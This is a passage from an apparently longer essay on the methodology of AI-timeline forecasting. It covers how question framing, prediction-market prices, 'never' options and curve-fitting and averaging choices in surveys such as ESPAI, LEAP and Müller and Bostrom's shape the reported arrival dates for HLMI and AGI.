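*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models the probabilities a person gives for each period as a mixture of what the person believes and an equal split among the periods offered. Suppose Ruth's answers are 70% belief and 30% equal split, which are invented weights. One survey offers her four periods, the last being "after 2040 or never", and another divides that last period into three.

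| Period | What Ruth believes | Her answer with four periods | Her answer with six periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027–2028 | 10% | 14.5% | 12% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 25% | 22.5% |
| 2033–2040 | 25% | 25% | 22.5% |
| After 2040 or never | 40% | 35.5% | 43% in total |
| – 2041–2060 | 15% | | 15.5% |
| – 2061–2100 | 10% | | 12% |
| – after 2100 or never | 15% | | 15.5% |

With four periods, the equal split gives a quarter of its weight to the time after 2040. With six, it gives half. Ruth's total for that time therefore rises from 35.5% to 43%, and the median calculated from her answers moves from May 2036 to July 2038. A surveyor who listed each year from 2027 to 2032, then 2033–2040 and "after 2040 or never", would get a median in early 2034, even though Ruth's beliefs are the same in all three surveys.

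If the model is right, a surveyor can correct for this by giving two random halves of the sample different divisions. In Ruth's case, the share that an equal split gives to the time after 2040 rises by 25 points between the two surveys, but her answer rises by only 7.5 points. The equal split must therefore have a weight of 7.5/25, or 30%, in her answer. Subtracting its contribution from the four-period answer leaves 28%, and dividing that by 0.7 gives her true 40%. With real respondents, this would work only for averages, and only if the two halves leaned towards the equal split about equally.

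Letting people express their doubt doesn't seem to solve the problem. In two studies, *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same dependence when people could give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure.

### Giving every interval a probability

The best evidence for interval questions comes from *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010). Participants saw the whole range of possible answers divided into intervals and gave each interval a probability, which could be zero. The probabilities had to add up to 100%.

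To compare these answers with ordinary 90% ranges, the researchers built a 90% range from each person's probabilities. They started with the most probable interval and added its neighbours until the total reached 90%, taking only part of the last interval where necessary. This table shows how often each kind of range contained the truth, which should happen 90% of the time.

| What people estimated | Participants | Range built from interval answers | Range stated directly |
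| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 88% | 74% |
| Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 116 | 74% | 29% |
| Year in which each 20th-century US president was first elected | 334 | 77% | 54% |

In the Pittsburgh experiment, people also gave their 5% and 95% quantiles separately, as in a fixed-probabilities question. The ranges between them contained the true value 74% of the time too, so the interval question did better than both alternatives.

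The question about presidents is the most like asking for AI dates because its answers are years. The intervals were the ten decades from 1900 to 1999, and the ranges built from them averaged 36 years wide, versus 18 years for ranges people stated directly. But participants knew that the answer lay within those decades, and forecasters of HLMI have no such limits.

The interval question made people's ranges wider, but it did not bring the middle of those ranges significantly closer to the truth in any of the three experiments. Wider ranges would help with overconfident forecasts, but these results give no reason to expect that an interval question would settle whether HLMI is 17 or 34 years away.

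In the Washington experiment, Haran and colleagues also varied how the temperature scale was divided. Some people got a scale spanning 100°F and others one spanning 200°F, each divided into ten or twenty intervals, with an open interval at each end. On average, people with ten intervals gave some probability to 4.2 of them, and people with twenty gave some to 6.4. People with finer intervals didn't use enough of them to make up for the smaller width, so their 90% ranges were narrower than those of people with coarser intervals.

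When each interval covered 10°F, doubling the length of the scale made no difference. The ranges were 33.4°F wide with the shorter scale and 33.5°F wide with the longer one. If people were simply drawn towards an equal split, they should have moved some probability to the extra intervals. But those intervals covered temperatures below −15°F and above 84°F, which people could safely rule out for a Washington winter. Forecasters of HLMI can rule out very few periods as confidently, so extra periods may well affect their answers more.

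### Are people less sure, or just filling in the boxes?

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the wider ranges might be an artefact. A participant who sees a row of empty boxes may feel she should put something in most of them, even if she thinks some of the outcomes are impossible. Her range would then be wider without her being any less sure of her answer.

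To test this, they measured confidence in the same way for everyone. Participants first made a prediction, such as how many points a football team would score that weekend. Some then gave probabilities for eight intervals. Finally, all participants said how sure they were that their first prediction was right or close to right, and in one study they could also bet on it.

In ten preregistered studies by Hu and Simmons, the interval question usually raised people's confidence and sometimes had no effect. Hu and Simmons had expected it to lower confidence. They concluded that spreading probability over the outcomes tends to reinforce what people already believe. They also found that the width of a person's 90% range was almost uncorrelated with their willingness to bet on their prediction (−.05 for ranges stated directly and −.11 for ranges built from interval answers).

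Haran and colleagues' participants left most of the intervals at zero, but a minority who fill in every interval could still widen the average range. Another of the 2010 results seemed to show a real change in thinking. People who had answered interval questions about some presidents later stated wider ranges directly for others, 20.8 years compared with 15.6 for people who stated ranges first. Hu and Simmons tested this more cleanly but did not find the effect.

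Because directly stated ranges are so narrow, accidental widening can help someone who only wants ranges that contain the truth often enough. But the amount of widening depends on the number of boxes, and a surveyor can't know which number is right for HLMI.

### Asking for the hazard year by year

A surveyor can also ask for the hazard directly: "Suppose HLMI has not arrived by the start of 2032. What is the chance that it arrives during that year?" This question suits people who think of breakthroughs as coming at a steady rate, but the answers are easy to combine incorrectly.

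Take a forecaster who answers 5% for every year. The chance that HLMI has not arrived after n years is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times, so the cumulative probability is

F(n) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived earlier, the probability that it arrives within 20 years is 64%. Adding the yearly figures instead gives 100% after 20 years and an impossible 200% after 40. The 5% for the twentieth year applies only if HLMI has not arrived in the first 19, which has a probability of 38%, so that year adds only 1.9 percentage points to the cumulative probability. Adding the yearly figures also moves the median from about 13.5 years to 10.

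Small differences in a hazard add up over time. A forecaster who says 3% a year instead of 5% gets a 46% chance of arrival within 20 years instead of 64%, although few people could explain why they chose 3% over 5%.

The opposite mistake is to treat ordinary probabilities as hazards. Ruth gives 6.25% to each year from 2029 to 2032. These figures should be added, which gives 25% and brings her total to 35%. An analyst who mistook them for hazards would instead multiply the chances of non-arrival and get a total of 30.5%. The wording of the question can cause this mistake. If a survey asks for "the chance that HLMI arrives in 2032", Ruth could answer 6.25%, or she could assume that it hasn't arrived earlier and answer 8.8%.

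Mowshowitz's recent forecast of AI that outperforms human AI researchers shows how much a hazard can differ from the probability for the same year. He gives a probability of somewhat under 50% for 2027, and writes that he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to such a system by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down. If we guess that he means 45% by the end of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2028, the probability for 2028 is 35%, which is lower than for 2027, but the hazard is 35/55, or 64%. So if the system does not arrive in 2027, he should be more confident about 2028 than he is now about 2027, unless the delay changes his mind.

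### Curves and contracts

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, users answer questions about dates by shaping a probability curve. This amounts to an interval question with very many short periods. The platform can read any quantile or cumulative probability off the curve, and a user can combine several humps, so Omar could show both of his peaks. If the question has an open upper end, users can also leave some probability beyond the last date on the axis. That remainder isn't divided by date, so if the axis ended in 2060, nobody could tell Ruth's 10% for 2061–2100 from her 15% for "never".

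Prediction markets express these probabilities through prices. A "yes" contract normally pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance (HR NEWS, 2026, *Betting on the Ballot*). A market on a date can offer a series of contracts, each of which pays if the event happens by a given year. Their prices work like answers to fixed-years questions, and subtracting each price from the next gives the implied probability for each interval. Here is an invented series for the arrival of AGI.

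| Contract | Price | Period | Probability for the period | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of 2027 | 12¢ | 2027 | 12% | 12% |
| By the end of 2028 | 22¢ | 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| By the end of 2030 | 38¢ | 2029–2030 | 16% | 8% |
| By the end of 2035 | 55¢ | 2031–2035 | 17% | 3.4% |
| By the end of 2040 | 63¢ | 2036–2040 | 8% | 1.6% |
| None | | After 2040 or never | 37% | |

The price shouldn't fall from one date to a later one. If "by 2035" cost 36 cents while "by 2030" cost 38, the implied probability of AGI arriving in 2031–2035 would be −2%. A trader could then buy "yes" for 2035 at 36 cents and "no" for 2030 at 62 cents, spending 98 cents in total. If AGI arrived by 2030, the first contract would pay $1, and if it arrived after 2035 or never, the second would pay $1. If it arrived in between, both would pay. The trader would gain at least 2 cents in every case, and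 trades like this should move the prices until "by 2035" no longer costs less than "by 2030".

In practice, such a mistake could last a long time. The trader might have to wait until the end of 2030 for her two cents, and a profit of 2% over four years is less than most savings accounts pay. Fees could easily use up that profit.

The differences between steps on a ladder can be fragile. *Prediction Market Odds Put Bitcoin's 2026 Peak Near $97,000* (Frances, 2026) reports prices from the prediction market Kalshi on 24 September 2026. They gave Bitcoin a 52% chance of trading above $100,000 during the year, 26% for $110,000, 16% for $120,000, 10% for $130,000, 6% each for $140,000 and $150,000, and 2% for $200,000. Subtraction gives a 4% chance that the year's peak lies between $130,000 and $140,000, 0% for $140,000 to $150,000, and 4% for $150,000 to $200,000. Hardly anyone can believe that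 Bitcoin might peak at $135,000 or $160,000 but not at $145,000. An error of one or two percentage points barely matters to a cumulative probability, but it can wipe out the probability of a narrow price range or a short period.

The prices must also come from the same moment. A day earlier, the $100,000 contract had cost 44 cents. Combining that price with the next day's 26 cents for the $110,000 contract would give an 18% probability of a peak between $100,000 and $110,000, instead of 26%.

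### Markets with one contract per period

A market can also sell a separate contract for each period, which makes it an interval question. The prices ought to add up to $1 because AGI can arrive in only one of the periods, but they often don't. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* has this form, with dollar ranges instead of periods. In early November 2026, buying "yes" on all seven ranges cost 111.5 cents, although at most one could pay out.

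The excess comes from the gap between buying and selling prices. "Yes" on a valuation of $1.50–1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and "no" cost 37.3 cents. Buying "no" at that price is the same bet as selling "yes" at 62.7 cents. The midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3 is 65.5, the percentage Polymarket displayed. The midpoints for all seven ranges add up to about 99%.

For less likely ranges, this gap is large compared with the probability. The 7% for $2.00–2.25 trillion lay between a selling price of 3.2 cents and a buying price of 11.1 cents. If a market on AGI had one contract for every year, most years would have a probability of only a few per cent, and prices this far apart would give little information about any of them.

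### Why a price may differ from a belief

The delay before payment is a particular problem for contracts on distant events. Suppose a trader is certain that AGI will arrive at the end of 2039, and she can earn 4% a year elsewhere. In late 2026, she should pay no more than about 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 thirteen years later, unless the platform pays interest on her money. Anyone who read her price as a probability would think she had serious doubts. She may also expect AGI to change what a dollar is worth, which would distort her price in the same way that it would distort her choices with a probability wheel.

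Traders choose to take part, and those with more money have more influence on the price. Market prices can be systematically wrong even on events that happen often. The Campaign for Accountability, an advocacy group, compared Kalshi's odds the day before each of 645 primary elections with the results. In the contests it classed as competitive, underdogs won about 30% more often than the prices implied, according to HR NEWS, which warns that this is a single analysis by a group with a point of view. If the same error applied to an AGI contract priced at 20 cents, the true chance would be 26% rather than 20%.

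The disagreement over what counts as AGI also affects prices. A trader bets on whether the platform will rule that the milestone has been met under the contract's terms. If she thinks AGI will arrive in 2028 but the platform won't accept the evidence until 2030, she would price the 2028 contract well below her own probability that AGI arrives that year.

### Polls in which people tick one period

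Some polls list periods, as an interval question does, but ask each person to choose only one. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to AI papers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not trained for. Some of the answers follow, as given in a Romanian press report, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

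| When AGI will exist | Share of researchers | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It exists already | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 46.6% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | 66.0% |
| Never | 3.9% | |

The other 30% gave different answers. The running total of 66% for the first five years is a share of researchers, not a cumulative probability of AGI, and it could be far from the probability that any of them would give.

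Suppose all 103 researchers had put 40% on the next two years, 30% on the three years after that and 30% on later or never. All of them would have ticked "within two years", and the poll would have shown 100% for that period, although each had given it only a 40% chance. Donald Michie's 1973 poll had the same problem.

Ruth's case is even less clear. Suppose the options for HLMI were two years or less, 3–5 years, 6–10 years, 11–25 years, more than 25 years, and never. She would choose 11–25 years, which has 21% of her probability, while the two options before it have 19% each. A colleague who was certain of 2045 would choose the same option. If the pollster split 11–25 years into 11–15 and 16–25, neither would be Ruth's most likely option, and she would choose an earlier one instead. Splitting the distant future tends to raise its total in an interval question, but here it would make Ruth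 less likely to choose it.

The Cybernews figures are also less precise than their decimals suggest. The 24.3% who chose the next two years are 25 people, and even if the sample were perfectly random, the true share could easily be eight points higher or lower. The 23 people who think AGI already exists probably differ from the rest mainly in what they count as AGI, so we can't learn much about future dates from their answers. Only 5.9% said that superintelligence, which would have to be far better than the best human experts, already exists.

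In the same poll, more than four in ten researchers put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Cybernews could have asked for probabilities for AGI too, by having each researcher divide 100% among the periods. The answers would have shown how sure each researcher was.

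## How should a question allow for AI arriving very late or never?

Ruth has no 90% year for HLMI, because she puts 15% on "never". If a survey asks for one and offers only a box for a number, she could record this same belief in three very different ways. She could type a million years and hope that the analyst understands what she means, assume that HLMI will arrive and say 40 years, or leave the box empty.

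ESPAI's fixed-probabilities form has boxes like this, and a few enormous answers distort the means. For a 90% chance of HLMI, the median answer in 2023 was 50 years, but Adamczewski reports a mean of about 457,000 years. For FAOL, the mean was about 508,000 years for a 10% chance and a million years for a 90% chance.

Roughly 850 people answered the HLMI question in this form, so a single answer of 390 million years would be enough to produce the whole average. Nobody is likely to have a considered view about AI that far ahead. Such a number probably means "never", but it could also be a protest against the question or a slip. For example, someone who types the calendar year 2060 into a box for the number of years seems to expect HLMI in about two thousand years. The median hardly changes in any of these cases, but the analyst can't tell how many respondents seriously doubt that HLMI will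 ever arrive.

### A box marked "never"

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 that asked by what year respondents would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability for HLMI to exist. For each probability, respondents chose a year from 2012 to 5000 or ticked a box marked "never". HLMI in this survey only has to match a typical human in most professions, a much easier milestone than ESPAI's.

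They invited about 550 people from four groups, and 170 replied.

| Group | Replies | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% | Mean year for 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 2247 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 2130 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 2292 |
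| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 2168 |

The whole sample's median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, although three of the four groups had medians of 2048 or later. People from the conferences on general intelligence sent 42% of the replies, and they expected HLMI soonest.

| Probability of HLMI | Median year, all groups | Mean year, all groups | Respondents who ticked "never" |
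| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 (1.2%) |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 (4.1%) |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 (16.5%) |

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of the medians and means, which makes the 90% date look too early. "Never" is later than any year, so the 28 people who ticked it belong at the late end of the ranking. If all 170 respondents answered, 142 of them named a year, and the reported median of 2075 lies between the 71st and 72nd of those years. Including the "never" answers moves the median to between the 85th and 86th, about 60% of the way through the named years, which could be well after 2075. For the 50% date, leaving out the seven people who answered "never" makes little difference.

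The mean can't be repaired this way. If the 28 who ticked "never" had chosen 5000, the last year on the list, the mean for 90% would have been 2647 instead of 2183. The two answers express almost the same opinion, but an answer of 5000 makes the mean much later, while "never" is left out of the calculation.

A tick sets only a lower limit on the probability a respondent gives to "never". If her curve never reaches 90%, she must put more than 10% on "never". So 28 people put more than 10% on it, and of those, seven put more than 50% and two put more than 90%. Ruth, who puts 15% on "never", would tick the same boxes as a colleague who puts 45% on it.

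Some respondents may not have thought their answers through. When asked earlier in the same survey which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, that answer means HLMI will never arrive, so they should have ticked "never" for all three probabilities, but only two people ticked it for 10%.

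Müller and Bostrom also told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, as ESPAI does for HLMI. This removes one of the ways AI might never arrive. Suppose that, of the 15 points Ruth gives to "never", 6 are for a war or other disaster that ends AI research and 9 are for HLMI being beyond human ability. Under the assumption, she drops the 6 points and divides her remaining probabilities by 0.94. "Never" falls to 9.6%, just under the 10% limit, so her 90% answer changes from "never" to 2099. A reader who wants to know when HLMI will actually arrive would have to add the chance of disaster back in.

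A "never" box doesn't help if the people who would tick it don't take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply, but only three did, too few to show whether sceptics had stayed away.

The share of people who choose "never" can be far higher when a poll takes a different form. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research, 123 participants said when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, 50 chose "never" and another 50 chose "more than 50 years". The 41% who chose "never" was ten times the share who ticked it for a 50% chance of HLMI. But each participant could choose only one option, so those who chose "never" did not necessarily think it more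 likely than not. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is also a harder task than doing most jobs.

### What a fixed-years answer leaves open

Forecasters can answer a fixed-years question without inventing a date. Ruth can give HLMI a 76.5% chance of arriving within 40 years, and the other 23.5% covers both later arrival and no arrival. But her answer doesn't show how she divides that 23.5% between the two.

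A fixed-years question can leave most of the probability beyond its last horizon. In ESPAI's 2023 round, the median fixed-years answer for FAOL was 10% within 50 years, which leaves 90% for later or never. A researcher confident of full automation in the 2090s and one who thinks it impossible could both have given low figures for all three horizons.

Fitting a curve to these answers requires an assumption about the remaining probability. Grace and colleagues use gamma curves, which always reach 100% eventually, so they treat all of the remaining probability as late arrival. When Adamczewski applies their method to FAOL, the combined curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Some of the respondents whose answers contributed to that date probably meant "never".

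### First whether, then when

In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute first asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It then asked for dates, assuming that this happens. The survey defined AGI as an AI system on sale that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

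The median expert gave 80% for the first part. For the second, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The Institute's heading for these results gives 2050 as the median forecast. The text below it states the condition, but a reader who remembers only the heading will think the experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050.

To find the probability without the condition, we multiply the two parts:

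F(t) = P(before 2100) × F(t, given arrival before 2100)

| Year | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Multiplied by 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

So the chance by 2050 is 40%, and the unconditional median comes later. The right-hand column reaches 50% when the middle column reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the middle column's 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so linear interpolation puts the unconditional median at 2057–58.

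The straight line makes this estimate approximate. Ruth's answers to such a pair of questions about HLMI by the end of 2100 would be 85% for the first, and October 2030, May 2035 and the end of 2045 for the second. Joining those dates with straight lines would put her median in February 2039, which is sixteen months too late because her curve rises faster at the start of the gap between the last two dates than at the end. The LEAP experts' curve may have a similar shape, in which case their median is a little before 2057.

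The chance given for AGI before 2100 can matter more than the dates. With the same three dates but a two-in-three chance, the median would be 2065. With a chance below one in two, there would be no median this century. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, also gave a median chance of 80%, and their conditional date was 2047. Together these imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, so their unconditional median is also later than their conditional one.

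All of these figures combine medians from separate rankings of the experts. The median expert on the first question may not be the median expert on the second, so the combined figure may not describe anyone on the panel. Here are three invented experts.

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
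| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40% by 2050, twice the true median of 20%. If B and C swapped their answers in the middle column, the experts would rank in the same order on both questions, and multiplying the medians would give the right figure. The real panel may look roughly like this, since people who are surer of AGI probably also expect it sooner. The Institute could find out by multiplying each panelist's own answers before taking the median.

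The method also depends on panelists keeping the condition in mind. Someone who answers the second part with her ordinary median has already allowed for AGI not arriving, so multiplying by 80% counts that possibility twice. An extra question, such as the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050, would show how often this happens.

One explanation for the gap between ESPAI's two forms is that respondents who name dates take arrival for granted. This fits the HLMI answers only if the typical researcher puts about 37% on "never". LEAP's median expert leaves only 20% for AGI after 2100 and "never" together. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, about five in six respondents named a year for a 90% chance of arrival, which should mean that they put no more than 10% on "never". More doubt would be reasonable for ESPAI's HLMI, which is harder than the milestone in either survey because machines must do *every*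 task, including physical ones, but 37% still looks high.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

LEAP's AGI question asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which may not be when it first exists. An expert who expects AGI in 2045, but thinks her colleagues will take five years to accept that it has arrived, should answer 2050. If she instead expects them to mistake impressive demonstrations for AGI, she should answer with a date before 2045. Since the question runs to the end of the century, the answer also depends on who will replace today's panelists.

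The Institute has good reason to ask about a future vote, because it wants to score its forecasters and a vote will produce a result even if experts still disagree then about whether AGI has arrived. But such a question is easy to misread, as the Institute found in 2025.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), described three scenarios for the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant if progress is slow, an effective collaborator if it is moderate, and able to match or surpass the best human minds if it is rapid. They asked what percentage of LEAP panelists will choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress, in a vote planned for December 2030. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow".

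When the paper came out in November 2025, it reported these figures as the average expert's chances of rapid and slow progress. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. A candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning, but not a 55% chance.

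Another forum writer, titotal, gives a numerical example in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice with probability 90% if progress is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. Her probability that "rapid" will be the most common choice is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, well above the 23% she gives to rapid progress itself.

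The survey adds a further difficulty by asking what share of panelists will choose "rapid". Suppose a forecaster sees about a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The most likely share is 20%, but the probability-weighted average is 36%. According to titotal, the Institute scores answers by squared error, so the forecaster would do best to give the average. Few respondents will work this out while taking the survey.

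The problem would remain even if the panel were unanimous and infallible. Bouchard compares the question with asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. If people gave the most likely percentage, someone who thinks an eruption 49% likely would answer 0%, and someone who thinks it 51% likely would answer 100%. If they gave the average percentage across possible futures, they would answer 49% and 51%, which could be treated as probabilities. So the original report was right only if panelists gave this average and also expected the panel to be right, or its mistakes to cancel out.

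By 2 December the Institute had corrected the paper to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of its authors, told titotal that the error had no large effect on the paper's five main findings, and titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate them. But the correction can't change how respondents understood the question, and at least one of them, the superforecaster David Mathers, said he had misread it.

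Bouchard's first complaint was that there was no option below "slow". The slow scenario already includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. An expert who expected less than this still had to choose "slow", much as Ruth has to type a year she doesn't believe in. One of the paper's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. If so, the 28% for "slow" includes both people who expect hardly any progress and people who expect a good deal.

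The AGI question of 2026 avoids the confusion over shares because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, but it still combines a forecast about AI with one about the panel. For the scenario question, titotal suggests asking experts first for their own probabilities and then for their predictions about the panel, so that the Institute can score the predictions and still learn what the experts believe. Doing the same for AGI would show how many of the years before 2050 the experts allow for building it and how many they allow for the panel to agree that it has been built.

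## How do a few answers from many people become one curve?

ESPAI's headline date for HLMI, 2047, is the year in which the average of about 1,700 curves reaches 50%. Each curve represents one researcher, who gave only three answers, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues clean the data, fit a curve to each person's three answers and average the curves year by year.

### Cleaning the answers

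Across all the timing questions in 2023, Grace and colleagues threw out about 1,350 of 17,793 sets of answers. Most of these were incomplete or had a probability of arrival that fell as time went on. When a question asked for a number of years and someone typed a number between 2000 and 3000, the researchers treated it as a calendar year.

Some people's probabilities added up to exactly 100%, which suggests they read a fixed-years question as an interval question. Grace and colleagues removed such answers only if the same person had also given falling probabilities elsewhere. A respondent who meant 10% for the first decade, 30% for the second and 60% for the time after that could stay in the data, and the analysts would read her 20-year probability as 30% instead of 40%. Mistakes like this make fixed-years forecasts look later than respondents meant. But Grace and colleagues removed only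 117 answers on these grounds, so the mistake may be rare.

In ESPAI, "never" was recorded as 100 million years, which probably explains the enormous averages among the fixed-probabilities answers. Four such entries among 850 people would put the mean date for a 90% chance of HLMI about 470,000 years away, close to the 457,000 that Adamczewski reports. If that is the explanation, only about one respondent in 200 typed "never" into ESPAI's number field. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, which offered a "never" checkbox, 16.5% ticked it, though for a different milestone.

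### One curve per person

Analysts fit curves because respondents did not all answer the same question. Some gave dates for 10%, 50% and 90% probabilities, while others gave probabilities for three horizons. To combine these answers, the analyst needs everyone's probability for the same year, such as 2043, which the respondents who gave dates did not provide. The longest horizon also differs between HLMI and FAOL. Grace and colleagues explain that this was a mistake in an earlier round, which they kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.

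They fit a gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times. Its probability per year, t years from now, is

f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

Here k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. The denominator only makes the total probability 100%.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a person's answers but usually not all three. Stretching the curve multiplies all its dates by the same factor, so the ratios between the dates depend only on k. Suppose a respondent gives 10% for 5 years, 50% for 10 years and 90% for 100 years. The 50% date is twice the 10% date, so k must be about 4.5. With that k, the 90% date is 1.76 times the 50% date, so a curve that matches the first two answers reaches 90% after 17.6 years instead of 100.

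A gamma curve fitted to two of the three answers sometimes comes close to the third. The median fixed-probabilities answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve that passes through the first and last of these points reaches 50% after about 19 years.

### How bad is a miss?

If no curve can match all three answers, the analyst needs a rule, called a loss function, for comparing how far different curves miss. Grace and colleagues used squared error. They squared the difference between each stated probability and the fitted one, then chose the curve with the smallest total.

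Adamczewski shows that this rule often fits two answers almost exactly without regard to the third. In his fixed-probabilities examples, the worst miss is always at 10% or 90%. One respondent thought the milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. That cut the chance that AI would take longer than 150 years or never get there from one in ten to one in five thousand. Adamczewski puts the ratio between the two sets of odds at 777.

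Squared error treats this as a small miss because the two probabilities are only ten percentage points apart. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, it is

L = −[p × log(q) + (1 − p) × log(1 − q)]

Log loss is smallest when q equals p, and with p fixed, it grows without limit as q approaches 0% or 100%. The table compares the miss at 150 years with a miss of about the same number of percentage points in the middle of the scale. The last column shows how far the log loss is above its minimum, using natural logarithms.

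| Stated probability | Fitted probability | Squared error | Extra log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 99.98% | 0.010 | 0.53 |

Log loss penalizes the miss at 90% about 26 times as much as the miss at 50%, so an analyst who used it would choose a different curve for this respondent.

Adamczewski also tried other standard families, such as the Weibull distribution, and curves of his own design that pass through all three points exactly. His own curves are proprietary, but he has published the fitted results. Minimizing squared error gave extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined, but neither the loss function nor the type of curve made much difference to the combined forecast.

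He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. Part of the reason may be that averaging shrinks the errors. If 15% of the curves are ten points too high in some year, the average is only 1.5 points too high. Most of the other fits were acceptable, and some of the errors probably cancel out.

### Averaging probabilities or dates

The rule for combining people's answers matters much more. An analyst can average everyone's probabilities for a given year or average everyone's dates for a given probability.

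Take two more invented forecasters, Nadia and Tom. Nadia's median is 2030 and Tom's is 2070.

| By the end of | Nadia | Tom | Average of the two probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
| 2035 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2050 | 99% | 25% | 62% |
| 2070 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |

Averaging their probabilities puts the group's 50% point at 2035, while averaging their medians puts it at 2050.

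The average of the probabilities reaches 50% so early because Nadia is much surer of her date than Tom is of his. With two people, the average reaches 50% when one is as confident that AI has arrived as the other is that it hasn't. If Nadia reached 70% only in 2065, Tom gave 30% by then, and their medians stayed the same, the average probability would reach 50% in 2065. The average of the medians would still be 2050, because it doesn't depend on how sure each person is.

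Averaging probabilities also makes disagreement look like uncertainty. Nadia considers arrival by 2050 almost certain, but the group average is only 62%, and it can't reach 90% until Tom's probability reaches 80%. A reader who sees only the combined curve can't tell whether each researcher is unsure or whether confident researchers disagree.

Grace and colleagues average probabilities across the curves from both question forms, with equal weight. At 24 years (2047), a straight line between the fixed-years averages gives about 39%, so the fixed-probabilities half must average about 61% for the combined figure to be 50%.

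Averaging dates wouldn't work for ESPAI, because a single "never", recorded as 100 million years, would outweigh everyone else's answers.

### Taking the median

The median avoids that problem. If a third forecaster, Lena, joins the group with a median of 2045, the group's median curve reaches 50% in 2045. It would still do so if Tom changed his median from 2070 to 3070. But for the same reason, the median ignores a well-informed minority with extreme views.

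In every example Adamczewski plots, the median curve starts below the mean and later overtakes it. For FAOL in 2040 and 2060, most researchers' curves are close to 0%, but a minority are much higher and raise the mean. In 2080 and 2100, the curves form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. By 2500, most are close to 100%, but a minority with low probabilities lowers the mean.

Clusters like these make the median curve steep. If 51% of a group give answers near 0% and 49% give answers near 100%, the median is near 0%. If a few people then move to the higher cluster, the median jumps to nearly 100%, although the mean hardly changes. The median curve can suggest near certainty about dates on which the researchers are sharply divided.

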